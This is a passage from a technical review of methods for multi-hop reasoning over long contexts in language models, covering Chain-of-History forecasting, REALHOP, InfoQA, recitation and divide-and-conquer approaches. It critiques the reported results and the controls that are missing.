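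The drop in performance that Wang and colleagues describe may well be real, since a fall from 0.556 to 0.302 is large. But they acknowledge that they tested only one model on one kind of task, and the precise figure of 43% has little support. A fixed share of the context window also can't be a general rule, because in tests by Wan and colleagues the same model began to fail at very different lengths depending on the number of hops.

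### Tasks whose work grows with the text

The amount of evidence can grow as well as the number of hops. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) tested GPT-5 on three tasks as a baseline for its multi-call method, using texts from about 8,000 to a million tokens. GPT-5 accepts at most 272,000 tokens.

In the first task, the model looks for one phrase or number in unrelated text, so the evidence stays the same size no matter how long the text is. In the second, called OOLONG, the model has to sort nearly every entry in a list into categories and combine the results, so doubling the list doubles the work. In OOLONG-Pairs, it has to find pairs of entries that meet some condition. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, and doubling the list roughly quadruples that number.

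GPT-5 did well on the first task even as the text grew. Its scores fell on the other two, and at shorter lengths on the pairs task (OOLONG-Pairs) than on the simple list task (OOLONG). It scored 44.0 out of 100 on OOLONG at 131,000 tokens, but 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs at only 32,000 tokens, about 12% of its context window.

The two scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks use different measures. Part of the failure on pairs probably comes from having to list every qualifying pair, which can make the answer very long. Chroma's copying test had the same problem. The three tasks also don't test hops, since sorting a thousand entries takes a thousand small judgements that don't depend on one another. Still, the same model, with the same context window, failed at very different lengths on the three tasks, and it failed at shorter lengths when the task required more work.

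A forecasting query may resemble either kind of task. If one chain of two events determines the answer, the amount of evidence needed is small and fixed, as in the first task. If the forecast depends on weighing everything a government has done over several months, the evidence needed grows with the history, as in OOLONG. Given the same list of events, a model could do well on the first kind of query and poorly on the second.

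### Whether questions need all their hops

All of this assumes that questions need as many hops as stated. Tao, Yuan and colleagues tested that assumption in *REALHOP* (2026). They took questions that a model had answered correctly, removed one piece of the supporting evidence, and asked again. If a question needs every hop, the model should now fail.

With three current models, removing a piece of evidence from a multi-hop question prevented a correct answer in only 27.4% of cases on MuSiQue, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 16.6% on HotpotQA. A model may know the missing fact from training, find it elsewhere in the text, or guess the answer from its type. Much of the evidence on position and distance in multi-hop questions comes from these three datasets. The models in those experiments were older and probably knew fewer of the facts, so these percentages may not apply exactly to them, but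 some of the "two-hop" questions must have needed only one hop.

Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions by replacing the names with invented ones, splitting some facts into parts that the model has to combine, and adding complete paths to wrong answers. If the question asks about a manuscript by a man's son, for example, the text also describes one by his nephew and names the museum that displays it. After these changes, removing a piece of evidence prevented a correct answer in 94.4% of cases.

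They added the changes in stages on 73 of the questions. These are averages for three current models and six older ones, including GPT-4o:

| Version of the questions | Accuracy, older models | Accuracy, current models | Removal prevents a correct answer, current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5% | 94.9% | 23.3% |
| New names and rewritten evidence | 58.8% | 93.0% | 57.9% |
| False paths added | 19.5% | 82.8% | 91.3% |

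New names and rewritten evidence made many more of the hops necessary but lowered accuracy only slightly. Adding false paths lowered it much more, especially for the older models. On the full set of rebuilt questions, 64 to 70% of the current models' wrong answers exactly matched the name at the end of a false path, so the models had apparently followed that path to its end.

Long texts make this harder even for current models. Tao and colleagues also built 216 questions of the same kind with prompts of 11,000 to 575,000 tokens, and 16 models scored between 26.1% and 82.6% on them. They don't break the scores down by length, so the results don't show where any decline begins.

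Second-order histories contain many such false paths. Every partner that Germany dealt with also dealt with other countries, and each of those is a possible answer to whom Germany will support. The path through Russia to Ukraine differs from the others only in the kind of events along it. A model that takes the wrong first step can still complete a chain and name a plausible country.

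## Chain-of-History prompting: selecting events before reasoning over them

Xia and colleagues designed their forecasting method, Chain-of-History, so that a model never has to read all the first- and second-order events at once. For each query, the model picks the events worth following up in one call, then forecasts from a short list built around them in a second call.

### The two calls

The first prompt contains a numbered list of 100 first-order events, followed by the query. The model is asked to return only the numbers of the events it would rely on if it had to guess the answer, up to a maximum of 30.

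A program then takes the other party in each chosen event, finds an earlier event in which that party was the subject, and joins the two into a history chain. The second prompt contains only these chains, the query, and an instruction to list every plausible answer, one per line, with the most likely first. In principle, the model could choose the best chains and the program could extend them again, but Xia and colleagues ran only the two-call version.

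For the query about whom the government of Nigeria will appeal to on day 340, the list of events starts with the newest, number 0, from day 339. The model returned 30 numbers between 0 and 56. Seventeen of them belong to the 30 newest events, so more than half of its selection matches what simply taking the latest events would have produced. It kept the government's optimistic comment on Nigerian citizens but dropped the aid the government gave them a day later.

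Xia and colleagues print four of the resulting chains. Two end with Nigerian citizens, one with Nigerian Muslims, and one with the correct answer, a member of the judiciary. The model listed eight names, with Nigerian citizens first, "Education (Nigeria)" second and the correct answer third.

In the printed example, each chain contains just one of the partner's past events, and Xia and colleagues don't describe how the program picks it. Nigerian citizens probably have dozens of events in the record, and most won't involve the judiciary, so the rule for picking one does part of the selecting.

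A chain can also lead the model to a wrong answer. In another query, the task is to predict whom the Saudi army will use military force against. The correct answer is armed rebels in Yemen, but the model ranked them second, behind the Cambodian military. In one of its chains, the Saudi army had wanted to meet with Thailand, and Thailand had used military force against the Cambodian military. The second event has the same relation as the query, which may be why the model ranked the Cambodian military first.

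### Turning the list into scores

The model's answers are only a ranked list, so Xia and colleagues convert each rank into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(α × rank))

They set α to 0.3. The first three names then score 0.43, 0.35 and 0.29, the tenth scores 0.05, and any entity missing from the list scores zero. The formula doesn't affect the language model's own results, because the scores put the names in the same order as the list. It matters when the scores are combined with those of a graph-based forecaster:

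combined score = w × graph score + (1 − w) × language model score

The weight w is 0.35 for ICEWS14 and ICEWS05-15, and 0.45 for ICEWS18. In the Nigeria example, the citizens lead the member of the judiciary by 0.65 × (0.43 − 0.29), or about 0.09. To overturn that lead, the graph model would have to score the member of the judiciary about 0.25 higher than the citizens. Xia and colleagues list as a limitation that the weight is the same for every query in a dataset, however reliable either model is on that query.

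### Scores alone and combined with a graph model

The baseline is the method of Lee and colleagues, which supplies only first-order events. Xia and colleagues reran it on the same model, Mixtral-8x7B, with the same scoring:

| Dataset | MRR, first-order prompt | MRR, Chain-of-History | Hits@1, first-order prompt | Hits@1, Chain-of-History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 | 31.79 | 34.51 | 22.38 | 24.20 |
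| ICEWS18 | 21.51 | 23.94 | 14.77 | 16.81 |
| ICEWS05-15 | 35.34 | 37.51 | 25.18 | 27.72 |

MRR rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points on every dataset. The smallest test set has more than 14,000 queries, so gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

The language model is still a weak forecaster by itself, and all three graph-based models beat it on ICEWS14. The strongest, TiRGN, improved from 42.93 to 43.94 when combined with Chain-of-History and to 43.27 when combined with the first-order prompt, so about a third of the gain came from adding a language model even without Chain-of-History. For the other two graph models, the first-order prompt provided between a third and a half of the improvement.

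Later comparisons can make the method look stronger than it is. Wang lists Chain-of-History on Mixtral-8x7B with a Hits@1 of 0.331 on ICEWS14, but that figure matches the score for Mixtral combined with TiRGN (0.3307). Mixtral alone scored 0.2420.

### What selection and second-order events each add

Xia and colleagues also ran a version in which the program took the 30 latest first-order events and the model had no say. For both versions, they measured forecasts from the first-order events alone and from the full chains. The four Hits@1 scores make it possible to separate the two changes:

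| Evidence in the final prompt | ICEWS14 | ICEWS18 | ICEWS05-15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 latest first-order events | 23.18 | 13.88 | 22.24 |
| The same, with second-order events | 23.74 | 14.17 | 22.48 |
| 30 first-order events chosen by the model | 23.86 | 15.34 | 24.84 |
| The same, with second-order events | 24.20 | 16.81 | 27.72 |

Without second-order events, letting the model choose the first-order events added 0.7 points on ICEWS14, 1.5 on ICEWS18 and 2.6 on ICEWS05-15. Adding second-order events to the latest 30 first-order events gained only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Adding them to the 30 the model chose gained 0.3 on ICEWS14, but 1.5 and 2.9 on the other two datasets. On those two, second-order events helped little unless the model had first chosen which entities to follow. This makes sense if most chains aren't useful and the first event largely determines which ones are.

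The effects on ICEWS14 are small enough to treat with caution. A single Hits@1 score there has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so each change equals one or two standard errors.

The 2.9-point gain on ICEWS05-15 may be too high. It uses a Hits@1 of 27.72 for the full method, but the paper's table on anonymised names gives 25.61. With the lower figure, adding second-order events to the chosen 30 would gain 0.8 points, and the full method would beat the first-order baseline by only 0.4. By a rough check using MRR, the lower figure fits better. Moving 2.9% of the correct answers into first place, mostly from second or third, would normally raise MRR by about two points, but it rose by one. The paper doesn't settle which figure is right.

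Xia and colleagues also shuffled the model's answers before scoring them. Hits@1 on ICEWS14 fell from 24.20 to 12.31, while Hits@10 stayed almost the same (51.21 and 51.09). The drop in Hits@1 shows that the model's ordering carried information, and the stable Hits@10 means the lists must rarely have been much longer than ten names.

### The comparison that is missing

The rows with the 30 latest and 30 chosen events have prompts of about the same length, so the difference between them shows that the choice of events matters, but not whether fewer events are better. The only sign of what shortening does comes from comparison with the first-order baseline, and it suggests that shortening hurts. On ICEWS18 and ICEWS05-15, the 30 latest events did worse than the baseline (13.88 against 14.77, and 22.24 against 25.18). If the baseline used 100 events, as Lee and colleagues did in their main experiments,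 keeping only the latest 30 removed useful evidence. The two prompts are also worded differently, so this comparison is only rough.

Xia and colleagues didn't report a test that gave the same model the same first- and second-order events both in one prompt and in two steps, which they would need to show that working in steps helps. Their chart of history lengths is the closest comparison, but its lists differ from those in Chain-of-History. If the chart's MRR scores lie between the axis labels of 33 and 37, some single prompts may have matched or beaten the two-step method's 34.51.

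The gain over the baseline therefore combines the effect of the information in the second-order events with the benefit of filtering and any benefit from a shorter final prompt. The missing test, giving Mixtral all 100 chains without filtering, would be easy to run. With one second-order event each, the chains contain 200 events, or roughly 2,600 to 6,000 tokens, which Mixtral accepts easily.

A third version could keep all 100 chains in the prompt and mark the 30 that begin with an event the model chose. If this version were as accurate as the two-step method, the benefit would come from pointing out the evidence. If it were less accurate, the other 70 chains would be lowering accuracy even with the chosen 30 marked.

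### Memory, names and extra calls

The events in these datasets date from 2005 to 2018, and Mixtral's training data may include reports of them. Xia and colleagues gave Mixtral the names and date from each test fact, asked whether it knew the fact, and removed the facts for which it answered yes. The removed facts made up 3.89% of ICEWS14, 5.87% of ICEWS18 and 5.67% of ICEWS05-15.

This filter is crude. For example, the model said it knew that Egyptian police violently repressed protesters on 2 December 2014, but it could have accepted this because it sounds plausible. A model might also deny knowing a fact that still influences its forecasts.

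Replacing every entity and relation with a number is a stronger check, because it hides what the events are about. On ICEWS14, this lowered Hits@1 from 24.20 to 17.00 and Hits@10 from 51.21 to 48.18. The model could no longer draw on political common sense, yet it kept 70% of its Hits@1 score and 94% of its Hits@10 score. Most of its performance must come from patterns that don't depend on names, such as which entities appear often or recently.

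Xia and colleagues attribute the loss to general knowledge about the names. Memories of particular events that the filter missed would have the same effect. Xia and colleagues didn't anonymise the first-order baseline, so it's also unclear whether the advantage of following chains depends on understanding them.

The method needs two calls per query instead of one, and the second can't begin until the first has finished. A full run over ICEWS14 therefore takes about 29,500 calls instead of 14,700. The two calls together process only slightly fewer events than a single prompt containing all 100 chains, about 160 (100 in the first call and 60 in the second) compared with 200. The saving would be much larger if the program attached many second-order events to each choice.

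### Later step-wise methods

None of the later studies examined here makes the missing comparison, although several research groups removed the steps from their own systems and measured how much performance dropped. Most of this work concerns question answering over temporal graphs, where the record contains the answer and the difficulty is finding it. A common test set is MultiTQ, which has about 500,000 questions on the events in ICEWS05-15.

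Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Plan of Knowledge*, have GPT-4o write a plan before any search begins. For the question of who investigated China first after Ségolène Royal, the plan is to find when Royal investigated China, find who did so after that date, sort the results by time and take the first. A version of Llama-2-7B that they fine-tuned then answers from the retrieved facts. *MemoTime* (2025) describes a system that arranges the sub-questions in a tree and can retry or split one when the search doesn't return enough evidence. The table shows the share of MultiTQ questions each system answered correctly with and without this planning:

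| System | All questions | Single condition | Combined conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan of Knowledge | 77.9% | 92.9% | 40.9% |
| Without the plan | 71.3% | 91.1% | 22.2% |
| MemoTime, with GPT-4o-mini | 64.2% | 73.0% | 40.3% |
| Without the question tree | 58.3% | 72.6% | 19.3% |

Planning roughly doubled accuracy on questions that combine conditions, such as "first" and "after", and made little difference to the others. But the plan also changes what the search finds. Without a plan, Qian and colleagues searched with the original question, which doesn't contain the date of Royal's investigation, so the model may have failed because it never received the right facts. The same problem affects the test of MemoTime, whose sub-questions guide its searches.

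In another test, Qian and colleagues kept the retrieved facts the same but shuffled them instead of listing them by date. Accuracy fell from 77.9% to 75.5% overall and from 40.9% to 34.1% on combined conditions. The order of the evidence evidently matters, but this doesn't test whether dividing the reasoning helps. They also varied the number of facts. Accuracy peaked at 20 facts and dipped slightly at 25, even though the longer list contained the answer more often.

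Researchers repeatedly point to errors in the plan itself. *RTQA* (2025) splits a question into a tree of sub-questions and answers each with facts from the graph. Qian and colleagues object that such splitting can produce sub-questions unrelated to the original, and *TKG-Thinker* (2026) names incorrect splitting as a common fault of earlier methods. Mistakes also build up during the search. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced Multi-hop Reasoning for Temporal Knowledge Question Answering* (2026) attributes them to the many similar relations a model retrieves at each hop, since one poor choice misdirects the next.

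A model that can change its plan seems to avoid some of these errors. *Let the Agent Search* (Lv, Yang et al., 2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a search tool and compared two ways of using it on MultiTQ. The model answered 76.7% of questions correctly when it followed RTQA's fixed procedure and 84.4% when it could decide what to search for next. Adding three worked examples raised the second score to 88.7%. *Temp-R1* (Gong, Liu et al., 2026) trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to work this way, starting with difficult questions so that it wouldn't learn shortcuts from easy ones. It reached 78.0%.

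Lv and colleagues compared two versions that both work in steps, so the result doesn't test steps against a single prompt. The freer version can also build up a long context. Each search returns up to ten facts, and the model chooses its next search based on the history of all earlier ones, which could contain 200 facts after the maximum of 20 rounds. The freer version's advantage more likely comes from being able to notice a failed search and try again than from a short context. When Lv and colleagues raised the number of facts per search from 10 to 30 on a sample of 700 questions, accuracy went from 89.8% to 90.6%. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra facts did harm.

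Work on forecasting has mostly moved the selection of events out of the language model. In Wang's system, a program scores chains for relevance and recency, requires each event in a chain to be older than the one before it, and separately picks individual facts informative about the query. A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B then answers in a single pass. Its Hits@1 on ICEWS14 was 0.371, falling to 0.339 without the selection of chains and 0.318 without the selection of individual facts. Selection can evidently help without a second call to the model, though Wang didn't test whether a second call would help further.

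*From Shared Patterns to Individual Evidence* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "two-stage reasoning" to mean two rounds of training for a graph-based forecaster. Unlike in Chain-of-History, no language model reads a list of events at either stage. In one round, the forecaster learns patterns shared by many entities. In the other, a small added component learns to use the names and few recorded events of entities that have only just appeared. On ICEWS14, the added component raised MRR from 0.192 to 0.226 on queries involving an entity with no earlier events.

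## Reciting evidence and answering one sub-question at a time

Questions about ordinary text can be split into smaller steps than Chain-of-History uses, because each hop usually has a definite answer that a model can write down and use in the next step. Researchers were already splitting questions this way in 2022, mainly to solve harder problems rather than to cope with long texts.

### Early methods

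In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a model break a problem into easier sub-problems and solve them in order, adding each answer to the next prompt. In one test, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a list, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". It first solved "think, machine" to get "ke", then added the "g" from "learning". On lists of 12 words, a version of GPT-3 got 74.0% right this way, compared with 31.8% with chain-of-thought prompting.

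These prompts were short, and adding the earlier answers made them longer, so the gain can't have come from a shorter context. Having the previous result ready to extend seems to have been enough. In most of the remaining errors, the model dropped or doubled a letter when joining the pieces.

Least-to-most prompting has the model list all its sub-problems before solving any of them. *Reason from Future* (2025) criticises this because intermediate results may show that the list is wrong or incomplete. Other methods choose each sub-question later. In successive prompting, which the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) summarises, the model uses the earlier answers to pick the next sub-question. In self-ask, the model writes sub-questions and looks up each one with a search engine, according to *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive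 Multi-Step Questions* (2022).

Khot and colleagues' own method alternates between reasoning and searching. In their example, the question is which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity comes from. A search for the ride's name finds a page that doesn't mention the country. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, which says that Mack Rides built it, and the program uses that sentence as its next search query. With GPT-3 doing the reasoning, the method found 11 to 23 percentage points more of the necessary paragraphs than a single search did.

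At the end, a separate call receives all the collected paragraphs and answers from scratch. Khot and colleagues found this more accurate than taking the answer from the reasoning the model wrote during the search. But the final call has all the paragraphs from the beginning, while the earlier reasoning started with only some of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of starting afresh.

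How a system links the sub-questions also matters. *Dep-Search* (2026) compares three ways of dividing multi-hop questions with Qwen2.5-7B. The model did best when it decided how many steps to take and how they depended on one another, and worst when it handled the sub-questions without explicit links to earlier answers.

### Copying the evidence into a fresh context

Du and colleagues use two calls to shorten the context. In the first, the model receives the whole text and copies out the passages it needs. The second call contains only those passages and the question. In one example, the question was what type of film both "500 Years Later" and "Manson" are. The model copied the two documents about these films in the first call and answered "documentary" in the second.

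Du and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B on GSM8K problems, with essays between the evidence and the question:

| Tokens of filler | Answering directly | Copying the evidence first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6% | 76.2% |
| 3,750 | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| 7,500 | 43.4% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 | 41.6% | 69.1% |
| 26,250 | 35.5% | 66.7% |

Copying first nearly doubled accuracy when the context had the most filler. It also raised accuracy by 5.6 points when there was no filler to remove, so part of the benefit doesn't come from shortening the context. Restating a problem before solving it may help by itself.

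The model lost 35.1 points between no filler and the most filler when it answered directly, and 9.5 points when it copied first. Copying errors could account for most of the 9.5-point loss. In Du and colleagues' separate copying test, the share of GSM8K problems that Mistral reproduced word for word fell by 10.7 points when 30,000 tokens of essays were added.

The evidence in this test is unusually easy to copy because it comes in one piece at the start of the text, under its own headings. On RULER, where the model has to pick the right documents from a large collection, copying the evidence first raised GPT-4o's score by at most 4.0 points. On the harder of two sets of questions, the score rose from 71.2% to 73.2% with 4,000 tokens and from 63.2% to 65.4% with 128,000. Lengthening the text therefore lowered the score almost as much with copying (7.8 points) as without it (8.0).

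The second call contains only the copied documents, so this decline probably comes from the first call, where the model seems to choose or copy documents less well as the collection grows. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on accurate retrieval. They left out the open models' RULER results because failed retrieval made those models do worse than when they answered directly.

Copying all the evidence first also requires the model to recognise it from the question alone. The question about the two films names both, but the *Dune* question doesn't name the actor, so the model can't pick out the passage about the actor in advance.

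It is also unclear whether the fresh context is necessary. In the copying test, Du and colleagues prompted the model to recite the problem and then answer it in a single call. Scoring those answers would have shown how much reciting helps when the filler stays in the context, but they report only how well the model copied.

### One hop per call

Wan and colleagues built a system called InfoQA that looks for the evidence one hop at a time. It would work through the *Dune* question like this:

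| Call | Sub-question | Answer | What remains to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who wrote *Dune*? | Frank Herbert | The birth date of the lead actor in the film that Frank Herbert directed |
| 2 | Which film did Frank Herbert direct? | Film F | The birth date of the lead actor in F |
| 3 | Who plays the lead in F? | Actor A | The birth date of A |
| 4 | What is A's birth date? | The date | Nothing |

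After each call, the program writes the answer into the remaining question and discards the model's reasoning. The next call receives the full text again with the shorter question. Each call therefore requires only one hop and contains no old reasoning, but the text is just as long and has the same distractors. A four-hop question about 10,000 tokens of text requires at least four calls, which together process at least 40,000 tokens.

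The capacity limit that Wan and colleagues designed InfoQA around is unproven, but the method could still work for simpler reasons. The table gives Qwen3-14B's average F1 scores on questions with two to four hops. Self-consistency takes the most common of five step-by-step answers. Self-ask here uses a single prompt to have the model write and answer its own sub-questions, without a search engine.

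| Tokens | Chain-of-thought | Self-consistency | Self-ask, one call | InfoQA, keeping old reasoning | InfoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 4,000 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
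| **Average** | **0.73** | **0.75** | **0.65** | **0.78** | **0.86** |

Self-consistency is the best comparison for judging whether InfoQA is worth the computation it uses, since both methods make several calls over the full text. InfoQA's average is 0.11 higher, and its lead is largest at 8,000 tokens.

More than half of InfoQA's gain over chain-of-thought seems to come from discarding earlier reasoning. The version that kept this reasoning averaged 0.78, only 0.05 above chain-of-thought. Asking sub-questions within a single call lowered scores on short texts and raised them slightly on texts of 8,000 tokens or more, but InfoQA scored higher at every length.

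Wan and colleagues also measured the value of decomposition by switching it off in InfoQA, and the version without it scored 0.65 on average. But it averaged only 0.61 on one-hop questions, where chain-of-thought averaged 0.98. A one-hop question has nothing to decompose, so switching decomposition off must have damaged the system in some other way, which makes plain chain-of-thought the fairer comparison.

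On four-hop questions, InfoQA scored 0.93 at 4,000 tokens, 0.69 at 8,000 and 0.30 at 10,000. If each of its four calls had succeeded as often as InfoQA did on one-hop questions of the same length, it would have scored 0.96, 0.92 and 0.85. So up to 4,000 tokens, InfoQA nearly removes the extra drop in score that comes from combining multiple hops with a long context. Beyond that, much of the drop returns, even though each call handles only one hop.

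The extra misleading sentences in the four-hop texts may be part of the reason, but they don't easily explain why the score more than halved between 8,000 and 10,000 tokens, when the text grew by only a quarter.

The results for the smaller Qwen3-8B are harder to trust. InfoQA averaged 0.74 and chain-of-thought 0.65, but at 8,000 tokens InfoQA scored 0.82 on one-hop questions, 0.28 on three-hop questions and 0.67 on four-hop questions. An extra hop shouldn't more than double the score, and with 300 questions for each combination, the difference is too large to be chance. At the same length, InfoQA did worse than chain-of-thought on one-hop and three-hop questions.

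### Reasoning and looking things up in one context

Written reasoning can help models find facts even when all the text stays in the context. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid up to 20 records in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked models to count them. Across 12 model comparisons, reasoning before answering raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points.

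Shan and colleagues then looked at attention in two of the models. When a model had to give the total immediately, some attention heads attended to many records at once. When it reasoned first, it listed the records one by one, and just before it wrote each one, some heads attended mainly to that record. Listing the records seems to reduce the competition among them for attention without removing any text.

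Accuracy still fell with length. With five records, Gemma-4-E4B counted correctly every time in passages of 1,000 tokens but only 43.3% of the time in passages of 20,000. If errors at each retrieval are independent, as Shan and colleagues assume in a rough approximation, Gemma failed at about 15% of its retrievals in the longer passages. The figure is based on only 30 prompts.

Reasoning can also make the next retrieval worse. Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*, gave models a long table that paired numbers with random codes. In one version of the task, the prompt gave the number to look up. In the other, the model had to work out the number by solving a maths problem. The table shows how often three models gave the right code:

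| Model | Number given, 4,000–32,000 tokens | Number worked out | Number given, 64,000–128,000 tokens | Number worked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 27.1% | 25.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, extended reasoning | 72.9% | 53.4% | 37.0% | 14.9% |

The models solved most of the maths problems, so wrong numbers can't explain the gap. To find the cause, Whitecross and Rahimi took cases with a correct solution and cut off the output where the model began to look up the code. They inserted the right number and the exact text that comes just before the code in the table, so the model only had to copy what came next. At the shorter lengths, Llama copied the right code in only 40.7% of cases and Qwen3-8B in 52.5%.

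Faulty copying therefore seems to cause much of the loss. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that the model's own reasoning distracts it, but this remains a hypothesis. Random codes are a harsh test because the model can't guess any part of them, whereas it might guess part of a name in ordinary prose. Some models had other problems. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B tried to look up a code in only 41% of the shorter cases in which it had solved the maths problem.

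Their remedy, RecaLLM, is a model trained to mark the start and end of each quotation. Within a quotation, it can generate only tokens that continue an exact passage from the prompt or its own earlier output. For example, after quoting "2880," from the table, it can continue only with the code that follows that number. An exact quotation can still be irrelevant, so the training also rewards the model for quoting the right evidence.

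The Qwen2.5-7B version's score for looking up codes after a maths problem rose from 23.0% to 97.6% with short contexts and from 7.5% to 86.3% with long ones, although no training text was longer than 10,000 tokens. Its RULER score at 128,000 tokens rose from 66.8 to 82.9. The Llama version gained 24.2 points at that length but did not improve at 64,000 tokens.

The gains were much smaller on questions about long documents in HELMET, a more varied set of long-text tasks. The Qwen version's score rose from 33.2 to 35.5, and the Llama version's fell from 36.3 to 34.8.

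Forcing the model to quote exactly may lower its scores on multi-hop questions. When Whitecross and Rahimi trained the Qwen version without this requirement, its average score on looking up codes after a maths problem fell from 92.8 to 72.1, but its score on multi-hop questions rose from 62.2 to 70.2. RecaLLM also had additional training that the untrained models lacked, so part of its overall gain may come from practice on these kinds of tasks rather than from quoting.

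Models can also quote too much. *Copy Less, Ground More* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of seven models' written reasoning repeats the prompt on long arithmetic problems. When the problems grew from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of three-token sequences in the reasoning that also appeared in the prompt rose from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus.

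Fang and colleagues measured how much of DeepSeek-V3.2's reasoning was copied, using ten-token sequences, and compared this with its accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, the model solved 55 to 64% of problems when less than 40% of its reasoning was copied, and 11% or fewer when more was copied. Correct solutions repeated more of the evidence and less of the other text than incorrect ones did.

A model may copy more because its reasoning has already gone wrong, so this comparison doesn't show that copying causes the errors. In a better test, Fang and colleagues trained models with rewards for repeating the evidence and penalties for repeating anything else. This raised average scores by up to 4.6 points more than training that rewarded only correct answers.

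### What to keep between steps

InfoQA can safely delete old reasoning only if it has already saved everything that later steps need. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tests this with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by taking many actions. Deleting all the earlier reasoning lowered the agent's score from 0.872 to 0.675, while keeping only the latest reasoning left it at 0.872. Once the agent had saved the relevant code to disk, deleting its later reasoning made no difference. InfoQA similarly saves each result by writing it into the question.

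How much earlier text a model needs to keep varies. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) has models reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens and carry a limited amount of text from one chunk to the next. Cutting that amount from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 made almost no difference to models in the R1-Distill family, but it lowered the scores of Qwen3-30B-A3B on competition maths and programming, where the reasoning was longer.

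Starting again can help when the earlier reasoning has gone wrong. *Dr-DCI* (2026) describes a search system that discards the reasoning but keeps the retrieved documents when the model reports both low confidence and a lack of evidence. A new call to the model then answers from those documents. Deleting the documents as well would be riskier. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) points out that a full reset can remove a misleading history but also loses evidence that the model has to combine from different parts of that history.

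### How errors pass to later steps

Wan and colleagues attribute most of InfoQA's remaining errors to shortened questions that lose a necessary detail, such as a date or what distinguishes two people, but they don't report how many errors this causes. Rewriting can't often go wrong in short texts, since InfoQA scored 0.96 on four-hop questions with 500 tokens. If rewriting causes the failures at 10,000 tokens, the model must rewrite questions much worse when the text is long.

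The same kind of loss could affect forecasting. In the Germany example, the second call needs the whole event. If the first call passes on only the name "Russia", the second has no record that Germany condemned Russia, and may pick one of Russia's partners instead of its opponent.

A wrong answer in an early step is harder to correct. If InfoQA's first call gives the wrong author of *Dune*, the remaining question is about that person and no longer mentions the book. The final birth date can then be wrong even if every later call is answered correctly. The full text is still in the context, but nothing in the question gives the model a reason to check the author again. With recitation, the second call doesn't include passages that the first call missed. Khot and colleagues' method keeps every paragraph it collects, so the model has a better chance of noticing a mistake, but the context grows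 with each search.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, measured how much these early errors matter, though in training rather than prompting. They combined small models' answers to easy problems into answers to harder ones, then trained the models on the results. In one task, a model had to find a route through a series of connected rooms. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began at 79.9% reached 19.4%.

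Splitting a problem into parts can also fail when every part is answered correctly. To add 1160 and 2245, one could add 11 to 22 to get 33, add 60 to 45 to get 105, and write the results side by side. Both sums are correct, but the final answer is 33105 instead of 3405 because the hundred in 105 was not carried into the first sum. Shin and colleagues found that training on such answers eventually made the model worse at addition, and that removing these cases restored the improvement. Removing them was easy because the rule for carrying digits is known. With questions about events or documents, it is much harder to tell in advance which facts a later step will need.

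The methods also differ in how much computation they need. With recitation, the model reads the long text once and then makes a short second call, while with InfoQA it rereads the whole text for every hop and has to finish each call before starting the next. Copying out the evidence first and then asking the sub-questions about the copy would take less computation than InfoQA, but it could fail on questions like the *Dune* one, where the model can't recognise all the evidence in advance.

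## Splitting the text among separate model calls

InfoQA gives every call the full text, so it can't help with difficulties that come from length itself. The alternative is to split the text and give each call only one piece. This shortens each call's input, but no call gets the whole record, and the partial answers have to be combined.

### A planner, workers and a manager

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, tested a simple version of this approach. One language model, the planner, receives the task and writes instructions for the other calls. A program cuts the text into chunks of equal length and sends each one to a worker. A manager receives the workers' answers, but not the text, and gives the final answer.

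The right question for a worker is often different from the original question. Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in a list, and the program splits the list into 4, 19, 23 and 7, 11, 15. If each worker returns the second smallest number in its chunk, the manager receives only 19 and 11 and cannot find the correct answer, 7. If the workers instead return their two smallest numbers, the manager receives 4, 19, 7 and 11 and can pick out the 7.

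This always works, because only one number in the whole list is smaller than the answer, so the answer must be one of the two smallest in its chunk. For the Kth smallest number, each worker has to return its K smallest. The planner wrote the correct instruction for this task.

The system did worse on a multiple-choice question about what people plan to wear to a master's graduation. It prompted each worker to look for evidence about only one of the four options, although any chunk of the text could contain evidence about all of them. It also prompted the manager for an overview of trends instead of the letter of one option.

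### The three losses

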